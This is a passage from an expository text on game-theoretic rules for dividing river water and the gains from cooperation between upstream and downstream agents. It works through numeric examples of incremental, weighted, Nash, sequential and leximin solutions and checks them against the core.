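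| Downstream | weak aspiration; independence of upstream benefits | drought | no contribution; independence of downstream benefits and of all inflows elsewhere |
| Upstream | no contribution; independence of downstream inflows | drought | weak aspiration; independence of upstream inflows and of all benefits elsewhere |

The money example illustrates the short proof for the downstream incremental solution. If water were worthless to agents 2 and 3, each would get exactly zero by the lower bound and weak aspiration, so by efficiency agent 1 would get the whole benefit of 39. By independence of downstream benefits, agent 1 then gets 39 whatever benefit functions the other two have. If agent 2 has its real benefit function but water is still worthless to agent 3, agent 3 gets zero and the first two agents share 65, so agent 2 gets 26. Restoring agent 3's benefit function raises the total to 169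 and leaves 104 for agent 3.

This derivation doesn't use the core, but it relies on a strong assumption. Independence of downstream benefits means that the price of water can't depend on how badly the buyers need it. In most sales, a seller who learns that the buyer has a very profitable use for the goods will ask for more.

A similar argument with inflows gives the upstream incremental solution. Suppose the inflows are (144, 0, 25). If agent 1's 144 units are removed, agents 1 and 2 get nothing by the drought axiom, so agent 3 gets the 60 that its own water yields. When agent 1's water is restored, agent 3 still gets 60 by independence of upstream inflows, and agent 1 gets the remaining 109.

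Some of these axioms conflict. Van den Brink, Estévez-Fernández and colleagues (2017), in *Inflow Independence in Transboundary River Problems*, prove that no efficient solution satisfies both weak aspiration and independence of upstream inflows. Suppose two agents have the same benefit function, √x, and all the water enters at agent 1. If 1 unit enters, weak aspiration limits agent 2 to a welfare of 1. If 8 units enter, the total benefit is highest, at 4, when each agent uses 4 units. Agent 1 can get at most √8, or about 2.83, so agent 2 must get at least 1.17. Agent 2's welfare therefore depends on the inflow above it, which violates independence of upstream inflows.

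The upstream solution does not satisfy weak aspiration, although the 2017 paper lists it among the solution's properties. In the money example, the upstream solution gives agent 1 a welfare of 169, while the whole river's water would be worth only 39 to it. The table above, from the earlier paper, is correct on this point.

### Should agent 1 get none of the gain?

Under the downstream incremental solution, agent 1 gets 39, the same as it would get by ignoring the other agents. Of the gain of 130, agent 2 gets 26 and agent 3 gets 104. Agent 3 pays 40 for its 144 units, or less than 0.28 each. If agent 1 had owned the water and the agents had traded at the market price of 1/2 per unit, agent 1 would have ended up with 89.

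Van den Brink, van der Laan and Moes (2010), in *Fair Agreements for Sharing International Rivers with Multiple Springs and Externalities*, object that this ignores the power of an upstream agent. Agent 1 controls the water and could tell the others, as a final offer, that it will use all 169 units itself unless they hand over almost the whole gain. Agents 2 and 3 would get nothing without a deal, so they should accept even a tiny share. The result would be close to the upstream incremental solution.

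Agent 1's poor result comes from the maximum, not the minimums. The core allows it anything from 39 to 169, and only the maximum keeps it at 39. That maximum counts what agent 1 could gain by using the water but leaves out what it could gain by selling it to agents downstream.

A milder maximum hardly helps upstream agents. The 2017 paper argues that the weak aspiration axiom leaves room to reward them for the water they pass on. But when all the water enters at agent 1, the maximum under this axiom is still 39. With inflows of (144, 0, 25), the axiom raises the maximum from 36 to 39, so agent 1 could get at most 3 of a total gain of 73.

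Ambec and Dinar (2010), in *Hot Stuff*, show how much this choice affects the solution. They combine the core with other upper bounds and look for the agreement that best survives drought. This gives a version of the upstream incremental solution, in which each country gets the value it adds for the countries downstream, up to its maximal benefit from extracting water. Among the agreements that respect the bounds, this one favours the countries furthest upstream.

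Ambec and Ehlers defend the downstream incremental solution as the only compromise between two doctrines that states invoke against each other. By this argument, giving agent 1 more means dropping the maximum and so taking one side's view of who owns the river.

They also defend the maximum by arguing that, since some agents must fall short of their aspirations, it would be unfair to let any agent exceed its own. The three agents' aspirations are 39, 52 and 156, which add up to 247, but only 169 is available. Agent 1 does best by this standard, reaching its full aspiration, while agent 2 reaches half of its own and agent 3 two thirds.

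The threat of a final offer also doesn't favour agent 1 in particular, because any agent who can make that offer can use it. If agents 2 and 3 offered agent 1 slightly more than 39 and refused to negotiate further, agent 1 would do best to accept. Being upstream gives agent 1 a fallback of 39, but not the power to make the final offer. Even 39 may be too high, since the law no longer recognises an unlimited right to use one's own inflow.

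These replies answer the charge of unfairness better than they answer a practical problem, which is that an agent that gets 39 with or without an agreement has no reason to sign one. In the 2011 paper, Van den Brink and colleagues wondered why upstream agents would agree. A small bonus would solve the problem, but any bonus would violate the maximum. Whether agent 1 should get more than a token amount depends on whether its right to use the water includes a right to profit from selling it, and neither doctrine settles that.

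### Splitting the gain by weights

The 2010 paper proposes a family of compromises called the weighted hierarchical solutions. It starts from the principle that the basin belongs to all its states together, and interprets this as entitling each agent to some share of the gains from cooperation. Each agent i gets a weight α_i, and the weights add up to 1.

Now imagine cutting the river just below agent k. The agents above the cut can achieve v_k by themselves, and those below it can achieve w_{k+1}. Joining the two parts raises the total to v_n. The axiom requires that the two sides split this gain in proportion to their weights, wherever the cut is. Therefore

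z_1 + ... + z_k = v_k + (α_1 + ... + α_k)(v_n − v_k − w_{k+1}).

In the money example with equal weights, cutting below agent 1 gives a gain of 169 − 39 − 0 = 130. Agent 1 gets a third of it, so its welfare is 39 + 43.3 = 82.3. Cutting below agent 2 gives a gain of 169 − 65 − 0 = 104, and agent 3 gets a third of that, 34.7. Agent 2 gets the remaining 52 of the total 169. Agent 3 pays 109.3 for its water instead of 40.

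Agent 2 has no inflow and gets much less value from using water than agent 3 does, but it still does better because no water reaches agent 3 unless agent 2 lets it pass.

Putting all the weight on the last agent gives the downstream incremental solution, and putting it all on agent 1 gives the upstream incremental solution. Putting half on each gives their average, here (104, 13, 52), which van den Brink, van der Laan and Vasil'ev had proposed in *Component efficient solutions in line-graph games with applications* (2007). Its defining property is that if two neighbours stop cooperating, the agents upstream of the split together lose as much as those downstream.

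All the weighted solutions lie in the core when benefits rise with every unit, so no group can do better alone. They also work on rivers with several springs, where no single agent is furthest upstream and the upstream incremental solution has no obvious counterpart. But the axiom doesn't determine the weights. Agent 1 gets 39 + 130α_1, which can be anything from 39 to 169, so agents who disagreed about the payments are likely to disagree about the weights.

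### Splitting the gain step by step

Béal, Ghintran and colleagues (2012), in *The Sequential Equal Surplus Division for Sharing International Rivers with Bifurcations*, start from the case of two agents. Each should get what it could achieve alone plus half of the gain from cooperating, because the gain needs both of them. They extend this down the river:

1. Agent 1 negotiates with everyone below it as a single party. Each side gets what it could achieve alone plus half of the gain.
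2. The agents below take their side's total, and agent 2 divides it in the same way with everyone below agent 2.
3. This continues to the last agent.

In the money example, agent 1 gets 39 + 130/2 = 104. Agents 2 and 3 have 65 left and can achieve nothing by themselves, so each gets 32.5. This is the only efficient division under which each agent would lose as much as the whole group below it if cooperation broke down. Agent 1 would lose 65, and so would agents 2 and 3 together.

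Béal and colleagues argue that water negotiators would find averages of several solutions artificial, whereas this procedure follows the river. They also write that the weighted solutions fail their two-agent test, but the solution with equal weights passes it, because it splits the gain equally between two agents.

The step-by-step method can give a group of agents less than they could achieve by themselves, which the weighted solutions avoid. Suppose all 169 units enter at agent 1, the benefit functions of agents 1 and 2 are 5√x and 12√x, and agent 3 has practically no use for water. Agents 1 and 2 can achieve a total benefit of 169 by themselves. The method gives agent 1 the 65 it could achieve alone plus half of the remaining 104, or 117. Agents 2 and 3 then split the other 52, so agent 3 gets 26 although it contributes nothing, and agents 1 and 2 together get only 143. Equal weights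 would give agent 3 nothing, because cutting the river just above it would not reduce the total benefit.

Béal and colleagues accept that their division can fall outside the core. They argue that the sovereignty doctrine applies only to single states, and their rule guarantees each state at least what it could achieve alone. The rule gives the same guarantee to every group made up of an agent and everyone downstream of it. But two upstream states can sign a treaty without the third, so what they could achieve together matters in practice even if the doctrine covers only single states.

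The method also covers rivers that split into branches, as the Indus and the Ganges do in their deltas. An agent just above a fork divides the gain equally with each branch. Béal and colleagues observe that such an agent is in a strong position because it can negotiate with several neighbours, but their rule doesn't reflect this. If agents 2 and 3 in the money example were on separate branches, the gain of 130 would be split three ways and agent 1 would get 82.3 instead of 104, even though it could now supply agent 3 without agent 2's consent. Agents 1 and 3 could achieve 160.8 together, but the rule gives them only 125.7.

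### Splitting the gain by bargaining power

Houba, van der Laan and Zeng (2014), in *Asymmetric Nash Solutions in the River Sharing Problem*, model the negotiation with a standard bargaining theory. Nash's solution starts from the welfare d_i that each agent would have if the talks failed. It picks the division that maximises the product of the agents' gains, and the asymmetric version raises each gain to the power α_i, which measures the agent's bargaining power. When the powers add up to 1 and agents can pay each other, this simplifies to

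z_i = d_i + α_i(v_n − d_1 − ... − d_n).

Each agent gets its fallback plus a fraction α_i of the gain. The legal doctrines determine the fallbacks. Under sovereignty, the fallbacks in the money example are (39, 0, 0), and with equal bargaining power welfare is (82.3, 43.3, 43.3). Under a strict reading of territorial integrity, agents 1 and 2 may not use any water without agent 3's consent. The fallbacks are then (0, 0, 156), the gain is only 13, and welfare is (4.3, 4.3, 160.3).

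| Division of the 169 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream incremental | 39 | 26 | 104 |
| Equal weights | 82.3 | 52 | 34.7 |
| Nash, sovereignty, equal power | 82.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Average of the two incremental solutions | 104 | 13 | 52 |
| Step by step | 104 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Upstream incremental | 169 | 0 | 0 |

According to a 2014 Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract on this work, upstream agents with enough bargaining power prefer strict territorial integrity to sovereignty. Suppose the inflows in the money example are instead (9, 16, 144), so that each agent's inflow is already its efficient amount. Under sovereignty, agent 1 gets 9. Under strict integrity, the fallbacks are (0, 0, 156) and the agents can gain 13 by agreeing. If agent 1's bargaining power is above 9/13, or about 0.69, its share of that gain is worth more than 9. Agent 1 can then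 benefit even though it loses its own fallback of 9, because agent 2 loses a larger one of 16.

Houba and colleagues also consider the opposite starting point, in which each agent begins with its aspiration and must give some of it up. In the money example, the aspirations exceed the total by 78. If each agent gave up 26, agent 1 would end up with 13, well below the 39 it can get alone. Such an agreement therefore also needs a minimum for each agent.

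### When every unit is worth the same

In all these calculations, the agents gain from cooperating because water is worth more to some of them than to others. If the agents only state claims, a unit is worth 1 to anyone who still wants it, so this difference disappears.

Van den Brink and colleagues apply their four solutions to this case. In the claims example, with inflows of (80, 10, 10, 10) and claims of (50, 10, 20, 90), the first one, two, three and four agents can jointly obtain at most 50, 60, 80 and 110. The downstream incremental solution gives each agent the amount it adds to this total, which is (50, 10, 20, 30). This matches the outcome of taking in turn, so no money changes hands. The same holds for all inflows and claims, because agent j always adds either its full claim or whatever water is left.

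This is surprising, because the same solution gave agent 1 none of the gain in the money example, yet here it gives agents 1, 2 and 3 everything they asked for and leaves agent 4 with the whole shortage. The solution favours downstream agents only when dividing the gains from cooperation, and here there are none because taking in turn is already efficient.

The other three solutions also take familiar forms:

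| Solution | Welfare | Payments needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream incremental | 50, 10, 20, 30 | none |
| Downstream | 0, 0, 20, 90 | none |
| Upstream incremental | 80, 10, 10, 10 | yes |
| Upstream | 80, 10, 10, 10 | yes |

The downstream solution serves the claims in order, starting with the agent furthest downstream. Both upstream solutions give each agent the value of its own inflow, like the no-transfer rule for rights. Agent 1 can use only 50 of its 80 units, so the others have to pay it 30 for the rest. If the agents refuse to pay one another, only the downstream and downstream incremental solutions can be used. These are the two extreme ways of serving the claims.

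Payments are again part of the solution when a unit is worth more to some agents than to others. Suppose each unit is worth 5 to agent 4 and still 1 to the others. An efficient plan gives agent 4 its full 90 units and agent 3 the other 20, for a total benefit of 470. The downstream incremental solution becomes (50, 10, 20, 390). Agents 1 and 2 give up all their water for payments of 50 and 10, which leaves them as well off as when the agents took water in turn. Agent 4 keeps the entire gain of 240.

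## Measuring what position does to the final shares

The downstream incremental solution favours agents at the bottom of the river in the money example and agents at the top in the claims example. But the agents in those examples differ in what they want and how much water enters at their location, as well as in position, so neither result shows the effect of position alone. Comparing agents who differ only in position isolates that effect.

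### Three identical agents

Suppose three agents each claim 20 units and the river carries 30. Either 10 units enter at each agent, or all 30 enter at agent 1. If position made no difference, each agent would get 10 units, which is feasible in both cases.

| Rule | Inflows (10, 10, 10) | Inflows (30, 0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking in turn | 10, 10, 10 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Sequential proportional | 5, 10, 15 | 10, 10, 10 |
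| Sequential constrained equal awards | 5, 7.5, 17.5 | 15, 7.5, 7.5 |
| Sequential constrained equal losses | 5, 12.5, 12.5 | 5, 12.5, 12.5 |
| Sequential Talmud | 5, 10, 15 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Geometric, γ = 1/2 | 5, 7.5, 17.5 | 15, 7.5, 7.5 |
| Serial | 3.3, 8.3, 18.3 | 10, 10, 10 |

If we test only the case of equal inflows, taking in turn looks neutral and every other rule seems to favour the agents at the bottom of the river. If we test only the case of a single inflow, taking in turn heavily favours the agents at the top, while the proportional, Talmud and serial rules look neutral.

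The result changes because upstream agents have access to the water earlier, while downstream agents can receive water from more places. If each of the three agents has an inflow of 10 units, 10 units can reach agent 1, 20 can reach agent 2 and all 30 can reach agent 3.

Under taking in turn, only the early turn matters. When 10 units enter at each agent, each wants more than its own inflow, so nothing flows on and agent 1 gains nothing by going first. When all 30 units enter at the top, agent 1 has first pick of the whole river. Under the serial rule, only access to the inflows matters. With equal inflows, agent 3 gets part of all three (3.3 + 5 + 10), while agent 1 gets a third of one. When all the water enters at the top, the three agents split it equally and agent 3's advantage disappears. The sequential proportional rule behaves in much the same way. Under constrained equal awards or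 the geometric rule, both turn and access matter, so agent 3 does best with equal inflows and agent 1 does best when all the water enters at the top.

Inflows of (10, 10, 10) test a rule on agents with equal inflows, and inflows of (30, 0, 0) test it on agents with equal access to the water. A state that regards its inflow as its contribution will think the first is the fair test, while one that regards the river as common property will prefer the second, so anyone judging a rule should run both.

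For rivers with a single inflow, Martínez and Moreno-Ternero call a rule progressive if the source gets at most the average of what the agents below it get, and regressive if it gets at least that average. Constrained equal losses is progressive on the (30, 0, 0) river, giving 5 units to the source and 12.5 to each of the others. Taking in turn is regressive there.

The geometric rule can favour either the agent at the source or the agents downstream, depending on where the source is. With three agents and γ = 0.4, if the source is at agent 1, that agent keeps 40 percent of the water and the other two average 30 percent. If the source is at agent 2, that agent keeps 40 percent and agent 3 gets 60 percent. In general, for a source at agent i, the rule favours that agent only if γ is above 1/(n − i + 1), a threshold that rises as the source moves downstream.

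### Why the proportional version favours the bottom

Ansink and Weikard prove that under the sequential proportional rule, each agent receives at least as large a fraction of its claim as the agent upstream of it. The product formula for unmet claims already implies this, but a more direct argument shows where the downstream agents' advantage comes from. Let p_i be the fraction that agent i receives, and c_Di the excess claim downstream of it.

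1. At agent i, the rule pays the fraction p_i of both agent i's claim and the excess claim below. So p_i c_Di units flow on.
2. Agent i+1 adds its own inflow, which makes p_i c_Di + e_{i+1} units present at its location.
3. The claims on that water are c_{i+1} + c_D(i+1). The excess claim c_Di is the same sum minus e_{i+1}, so the claims come to c_Di + e_{i+1}.
4. Dividing the water by the claims gives p_{i+1} = (p_i c_Di + e_{i+1}) / (c_Di + e_{i+1}).

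This is a weighted average of p_i and 1, because the water from upstream covers a fraction p_i of the need it was meant for, while agent i+1's inflow covers an equal amount of need in full. Since p_i is below 1 when water is short, p_{i+1} is at least p_i, and the two are equal if nothing enters at agent i+1. Agents share their inflows only with those below them.

In the claims example, agent 1 receives 0.571 of its claim. Agent 2 receives (0.571 × 90 + 10)/100 = 0.614 of its claim, and agents 3 and 4 receive 0.653 and 0.691. (Ansink and Weikard's running text mistakenly gives 0.73, 0.76, 0.79 and 0.82, but their table has the correct values.) The formula also gives the size of each increase. At agent 2, the inflow of 10 is a tenth of the claims of 100, so the fraction rises by a tenth of the gap between agent 1's fraction and 1.

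The theorem covers only the proportional rule and concerns fractions of claims, not amounts. The sequential version of constrained equal awards gave the top farm eight times as much as the bottom one on the river with five farms and a single inflow at the top. Ansink and Weikard say that no general statement is possible about whether an upstream or a downstream position is better.

### Seven rules on the claims example

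With inflows of (80, 10, 10, 10) and claims of (50, 10, 20, 90), the rules give the following amounts, with the fraction of each agent's claim in brackets.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking in turn | 50 (1.00) | 10 (1.00) | 20 (1.00) | 30 (0.33) |
| Sequential proportional | 28.6 (0.57) | 6.1 (0.61) | 13.1 (0.65) | 62.2 (0.69) |
| Sequential constrained equal awards | 40 (0.80) | 10 (1.00) | 20 (1.00) | 40 (0.44) |
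| Sequential constrained equal losses | 20 (0.40) | 0 (0.00) | 10 (0.50) | 80 (0.89) |
| Sequential Talmud | 25 (0.50) | 5 (0.50) | 10 (0.50) | 70 (0.78) |
| Geometric, γ = 1/2 | 40 (0.80) | 25 (2.50) | 17.5 (0.88) | 27.5 (0.31) |
| Serial | 20 (0.40) | 23.3 (2.33) | 28.3 (1.42) | 38.3 (0.43) |

An agent with a fraction above 1 has more rights than it needs. If such agents let the surplus flow on for free, and each agent below took what it still lacked, the geometric division would become (40, 10, 20, 40), the same as under constrained equal awards. The serial division would become (20, 10, 20, 60). The merits of these two rules therefore depend partly on whether agents will sell, give away or keep their spare rights.

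The table mixes the effect of position with the effect of claims. Agent 4 gets the smallest fraction under constrained equal awards mainly because it has the largest claim. One way to separate the two effects is to swap the claims of agents 1 and 4, keep the inflows where they are, and run the rule again.

| Claimant | Sequential proportional: at the top | At the bottom | Taking in turn: at the top | At the bottom |
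| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims 90 | 51.4 | 62.2 | 80 | 30 |
| Claims 50 | 28.6 | 38.1 | 50 | 10 |

The bottom place gives either claimant about 10 more units than the top place under the proportional version, while the top place gives 40 or 50 more under taking in turn. The same comparison can be made on a real river for any rule and any two users whose claims are known.

### Tests for a finished division

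Few people dispute that equals should get equal shares, but the parties on a river have to agree on what makes them equal. If agents with the same claim and the same inflow are equals, then only taking in turn gives the three identical agents with 10 units each the equal shares they should get. Ansink and Weikard accept that their rules fail this test, even when an equal division is feasible, because they want an agent's position on the river to influence its share.

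Estévez-Fernández and colleagues define equals by comparing the water that can reach each agent instead of the inflows. Under this definition, the three agents are equals only when all 30 units enter at the top. The sequential proportional rule always passes this version of the test, because the fraction rises only where water enters. The serial rule also passes. The Talmud rule passes with three agents but fails on the river with five farms, where it gives some farms 25 units and others 12.5.

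A stricter test is impartiality to location, which Ansink and Weikard proposed for rivers that lose water on the way. In their model all the water enters at the top, so agents with equal claims can always receive equal amounts. This may be impossible when water also enters further down. If two agents each claim 20 units and the inflows are (5, 15), agent 1 can never get more than 5. On such rivers, we can at most require that agents with equal claims get equal shares unless water would have to flow upstream.

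All seven rules in the table are monotonic in resources, so no agent loses when more water enters. Ansink and Weikard note that monotonicity also protects the others when an agent drops out. But the rules differ in who gains. Suppose 20 more units enter at agent 2 in the claims example. Taking in turn and the sequential version of constrained equal awards both give all 20 to agent 4. The serial rule gives 6.7 units to each of agents 2, 3 and 4. Under constrained equal losses, agent 1 gains 10 of the 20 units by keeping more of its own water.

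Osório (2014), in *A Sequential Allocation Problem*, requires that every agent receive some water as a minimum share, even in the worst case. Taking in turn violates this requirement whenever an upstream agent wants all the water and no more enters downstream. Constrained equal losses violates it in the claims example, where agent 2 gets nothing although it asks only for the 10 units that enter at its own location.

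Osório suggests that the parties can first set aside a minimum for every agent, or for the river's wildlife, and then apply the rule to the rest. If each agent in the claims example first keeps 5 units of its own inflow, constrained equal losses gives (20, 5, 7.5, 77.5) instead of (20, 0, 10, 80). Agent 2's 5 units come equally out of the shares of agents 3 and 4, and agent 1's share doesn't change.

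### Treating the order only as a physical limit

The most direct way to treat equal claims equally is to apply a bankruptcy rule to the river as if it were a single estate, and to depart from the result only where water would have to flow upstream. In *Allocation rules on networks*, İlkılıç and Kayi (2014) do this for any network that links sources of water to people with claims. In the case of a river, each inflow can supply the agent at its location and everyone below. They take a principle for dividing something between two people, such as equal or proportional division, and require the rule to preserve it for every pair as far as the network allows. Each principle leads to exactly one rule, which is also the only one that satisfies their Rawlsian criterion for the allocation as a whole. In the working paper, Ilkilic and Kayi (2012) built equal treatment of equals into the principles.

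Suppose the three farms, with inflows of 6, 1 and 5, divide the river as equally as possible, and each could use at least 5 units. The water available per farm is 6 for the top farm alone, 3.5 for the top two and 4 for all three. The lowest average sets the tightest limit, so the top two farms get 3.5 each and the bottom farm keeps its 5. This is the closest feasible division to (4, 4, 4), whereas the serial rule gives (2, 2.5, 7.5).

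In the claims example, no limit gets in the way, so the direct approach gives the ordinary bankruptcy division.

| Bankruptcy rule | River as one estate | Sequential version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 32.4, 6.5, 12.9, 58.2 | 28.6, 6.1, 13.1, 62.2 |
| Constrained equal awards | 40, 10, 20, 40 | 40, 10, 20, 40 |
| Constrained equal losses | 33.3, 0, 3.3, 73.3 | 20, 0, 10, 80 |
| Talmud | 27.5, 5, 10, 67.5 | 25, 5, 10, 70 |

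The gap between the two divisions measures how dividing the resource in river order changes each agent's share. Agent 1 loses 3.8 units under the proportional rule and nothing under constrained equal awards. It loses 13.3 units under constrained equal losses because the sequential version counts agents 2 to 4 as one claimant.

Ansink and Weikard object that the direct approach gives an agent no credit for its own inflow. The approach also isn't neutral about position. Suppose agent 1 is upstream of agent 2, each claims 20 units, and 20 units enter in total. If all the water enters at agent 1, each gets 10, but if it all enters at agent 2, agent 1 gets nothing. The physical limits only ever reduce the shares of upstream agents, so the agent at the top has to share a large inflow but gets no water from the others when its own inflow is small. Only payments could correct this.

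### Ranking divisions by the worst-off agent

The tests so far reject some divisions, but choosing between two imperfect ones requires a ranking. The leximin ordering, defined in the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), ranks a division higher if its worst-off agent has more. If the worst-off agents tie, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. The ranking depends only on the amounts, not on who holds them or where they are on the river, so (20, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 20) rank equally.

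The ranking of the rules depends on whether one measures an agent's share as a fraction of its claim or as an amount of water. The sequential proportional rule ranks first by fraction among the seven rules in the comparison table, since its lowest fraction is 0.57, and constrained equal losses ranks last. The serial rule ranks first by amount, because every agent gets at least 20 units. Applying the proportional rule to the river as a single estate gives every agent 0.65 of its claim, a higher minimum than any of the seven rules.

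Where agents can pay each other, money is the natural measure. In *Fair social orderings for the sharing of international rivers* (2020), Öztürk starts from a list of entitlements r, the amount of water that each agent has a right to. An agent's r-equivalent is the sum of money that, together with its entitlement, would be worth as much to it as what it actually gets. If agent i ends up with welfare z_i, its r-equivalent is

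m_i = z_i − b_i(r_i).

Öztürk ranks divisions by applying leximin to these numbers, then looks for the highest-ranked division in the core, where no group can do better alone. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero point out that the entitlements don't have to be feasible, and that their own rules for rights could provide them.

In the money example, the three agents have a total welfare of 169 to divide. Without the core constraints, leximin would make their r-equivalents equal.

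| Entitlements | Equal r-equivalents | Best division in the core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-transfer: 169, 0, 0 | 82.3, 43.3, 43.3 | the same |
| Geometric, γ = 1/2: 84.5, 42.25, 42.25 | 40.1, 38.5, 90.5 | the same |
| Serial: 56.3, 56.3, 56.3 | 31.3, 38.8, 98.9 | 39, 35, 95 |
| Full-transfer: 0, 0, 169 | 4.3, 4.3, 160.3 | 39, 26, 104 |
| None: 0, 0, 0 | 56.3, 56.3, 56.3 | the same |

With serial rights, equal r-equivalents would give agent 1 only 31.3, less than the 39 it can get by keeping all the water. Divisions in the core must give it at least 39, so it gets 39, and agents 2 and 3 share the rest so that their r-equivalents are equal. With full-transfer rights, the best division in the core is the downstream incremental solution. Öztürk proves that the class contains this solution and some new ones. According to the ILLC's announcement of a 2019 seminar by Öztürk, an earlier version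 of the method, which preferred the more equal list of r-equivalents, also led to an egalitarian solution that Dutta and Ray proposed in 1989. With no entitlements, that version picks the most equal division in the core.

Here, "worst-off" means the agent that falls furthest short of its entitlement, not the poorest one. With full-transfer rights, agent 3 is the worst-off even though it has 104 of the 169. The choice of entitlements therefore settles much of the dispute before the agents are ranked. The core settles another part because it guarantees agent 1 at least 39 whatever the entitlements are, a guarantee that comes from the doctrine of absolute territorial sovereignty.

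### Should a good position count?

One case for letting it count is that agreements need consent. Osório argues that an agent won't accept less than someone further down the river, because both know that the upstream agent could simply take more. Osório considers a river on which all the water enters at the top and nobody states a claim. Together with the minimum share, the argument leaves many possible divisions. If three agents share 6 units in whole numbers, (4, 1, 1), (3, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2) qualify. Osório gives each of them equal weight and takes the average. As the units become smaller, the shares approach 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. The general formula is

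x_i = (E/n)(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + ... + 1/n).

These numbers are the average of three extreme divisions: agent 1 takes everything, agents 1 and 2 split it equally, and all three split it equally. For 30 units, the average is (18.3, 8.3, 3.3). The serial division for inflows of (10, 10, 10) gives the same shares in reverse order, (3.3, 8.3, 18.3), so the two rules are equally unequal and differ only in which end of the river they favour.

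Osório suggests that allowing some agents to get nothing would tilt the shares further upstream. This happens in small examples, but not in the limit, because divisions with a zero share become a vanishing part of the total. A more serious weakness is weighting all divisions equally, which Osório defends as unbiased. An upstream state could reply that the divisions favouring it are more likely. Osório also notes that the formula's shares for two agents, 75 and 25 percent, are close to what people keep and give in dictator games. But the recipients in those games have no say, so their shares aren't evidence of what a downstream state would accept.

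There is also a practical case for upstream priority. When the flow is uncertain, a division may have to change after the parties have agreed on it. Ansink and Weikard show in *Composition properties in the river claims problem* (2015) that only the Harmon rule satisfies all of their conditions for such changes. This is a reason to prefer the rule where flows are erratic and recalculating shares would cause disputes, but it doesn't imply that upstream agents deserve more.

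The opposing view is that position is luck, as in the Rawlsian argument Ansink and Weikard give for impartiality. The argument is stronger for countries than for farms. A farmer who bought a plot at the end of a canal may have paid less for it because of the poor supply, in which case an equal share of water would compensate that farmer twice.

If position shouldn't affect the shares because it is a matter of luck, it is hard to see why inflows should, since the rain that falls on a country's territory is also a matter of luck. Supporters of the argument may not want to go that far. The argument also gives no reason to favour downstream agents as such. On the river with equal inflows, the sequential proportional rule gives agent 3 three times as much as agent 1, and someone who regards position as luck should object to that as much as to the (20, 10, 0) split from taking in turn.

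Compensation also reduces the total amount of water that reaches the agents when some is lost on the way. Suppose ten agents with equal claims share 100 units that enter at the top, and a tenth of the water is lost at each step. If each agent bears the loss on the way to its own location, agent 1 gets 10 units, agent 10 gets 3.9, and the agents receive 65.1 units in total. If everyone receives the same amount, each gets 5.9 units, and the total falls to 59.5.

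## Checking that the division holds

A division can pass every fairness test and still fail. Some agents may refuse to sign because they would gain more from a smaller agreement among themselves. Others may sign but then keep the water they promised, because in a dry year it is worth more to them than the payment. An arbitrator can check for both problems before proposing a division.

### Could a group do better by itself?

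The core check compares what the proposed division gives each group of agents in total with what the group could secure by itself. With the benefit functions of the money example, 3√x, 4√x and 12√x, and inflows of (144, 0, 25), the efficient plan is (9, 16, 144), which has a total benefit of 169.

| Group | Can secure by itself |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 |
| 1 and 2 | 60 |
| 2 and 3 | 60 |
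| 1 and 3 | 96 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 169 |

The division (40, 10, 119) gives each agent more than it could get alone. But agents 1 and 2 together get only 50 and could get 60 by sharing agent 1's water, so the division fails.

Together, agents 1 and 3 can secure only 96, the sum of what each can get alone, because agent 2 would take any water that agent 1 sent past it. When more water is always better, the same reasoning applies to every group with a gap in it, so the arbitrator only needs to check groups of consecutive agents. On a river with ten agents, that leaves 55 groups to check instead of 1,023.

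The game is also convex, which means that an agent adds at least as much to a group as it adds to any part of that group. Agent 2 adds nothing by itself, 24 to agent 1, and 73 to agents 1 and 3 together, because it connects them. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971 that convex games have a large core. If the agents join one at a time, in any order, and each receives what it adds on joining, the resulting division is in the core, and so is every average of such divisions.

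| Order of joining | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 36 | 24 | 109 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 109 |
| 1, 3, 2 or 3, 1, 2 | 36 | 73 | 60 |
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1 | 109 | 0 | 60 |

The order 1, 2, 3 gives the downstream incremental solution, and 3, 2, 1 gives the upstream incremental solution. The average over all six orders, known as the Shapley value, is (64.3, 28.3, 76.3). The check rules out little here, since agent 2, which has no inflow, can get anything from 0 to 73.

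According to *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024), a group gets its maximum if it chooses its water before the outsiders do, and its minimum if it chooses after them. The outsiders' behaviour doesn't affect the core check as long as nobody ever has enough water, because an outsider upstream then lets nothing pass.

### When agents can have enough

If agents have satiation points, a satisfied agent lets water through, so the agents on either side of it can trade. Ambec, Dinar and McKinney (2013) give an example in *Water sharing agreements sustainable to reduced flows*. Three agents each have the benefit function x(12 − x), which peaks at 36 when an agent uses 6 units. The inflows are (4, 6, 2), so agent 2 starts with all it wants. The efficient plan gives each agent 4 units, for a total benefit of 96.

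The upstream incremental solution gives (32, 44, 20), which leaves agents 1 and 3 with 52 between them. If agent 1 sent one unit past agent 2, agents 1 and 3 would each have 3 units and a joint benefit of 54. The solution therefore fails the core check, which it always passes when more water is better. It also gives agent 2 more than the 36 it could get from unlimited water. To fix this, Ambec and colleagues cap each agent at its satiated benefit and give the excess to the next agent downstream. Here the 8 units of welfare above agent 2's cap go to agent 3, and the division becomes (32, 36, 28), which is also the downstream incremental solution.

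What a group can secure now depends on what the outsiders do. Ambec and Ehlers compute what it can secure by working backwards from the last agent. At each location, for every amount of water that might arrive, they find the best use for the agent there and any partners it has downstream. Each agent takes into account how the agents downstream will react.

In a variation on one of their examples, the inflows are (5, 5, 0), agents 1 and 2 have the benefit function x(12 − x), and agent 3 has the benefit function 10x(12 − x). Suppose agents 1 and 3 have formed a pair.

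1. Agent 3 uses everything that arrives, up to 6 units.
2. Agent 2 has 5 units and wants 6, so it keeps the first unit that reaches it and passes on the rest.
3. Agent 1 compares its options. If it keeps its water, the pair gets 35. If it passes on one unit, agent 2 takes it and the pair gets only 32. If it passes on all five, agent 3 receives four and the pair gets 320.

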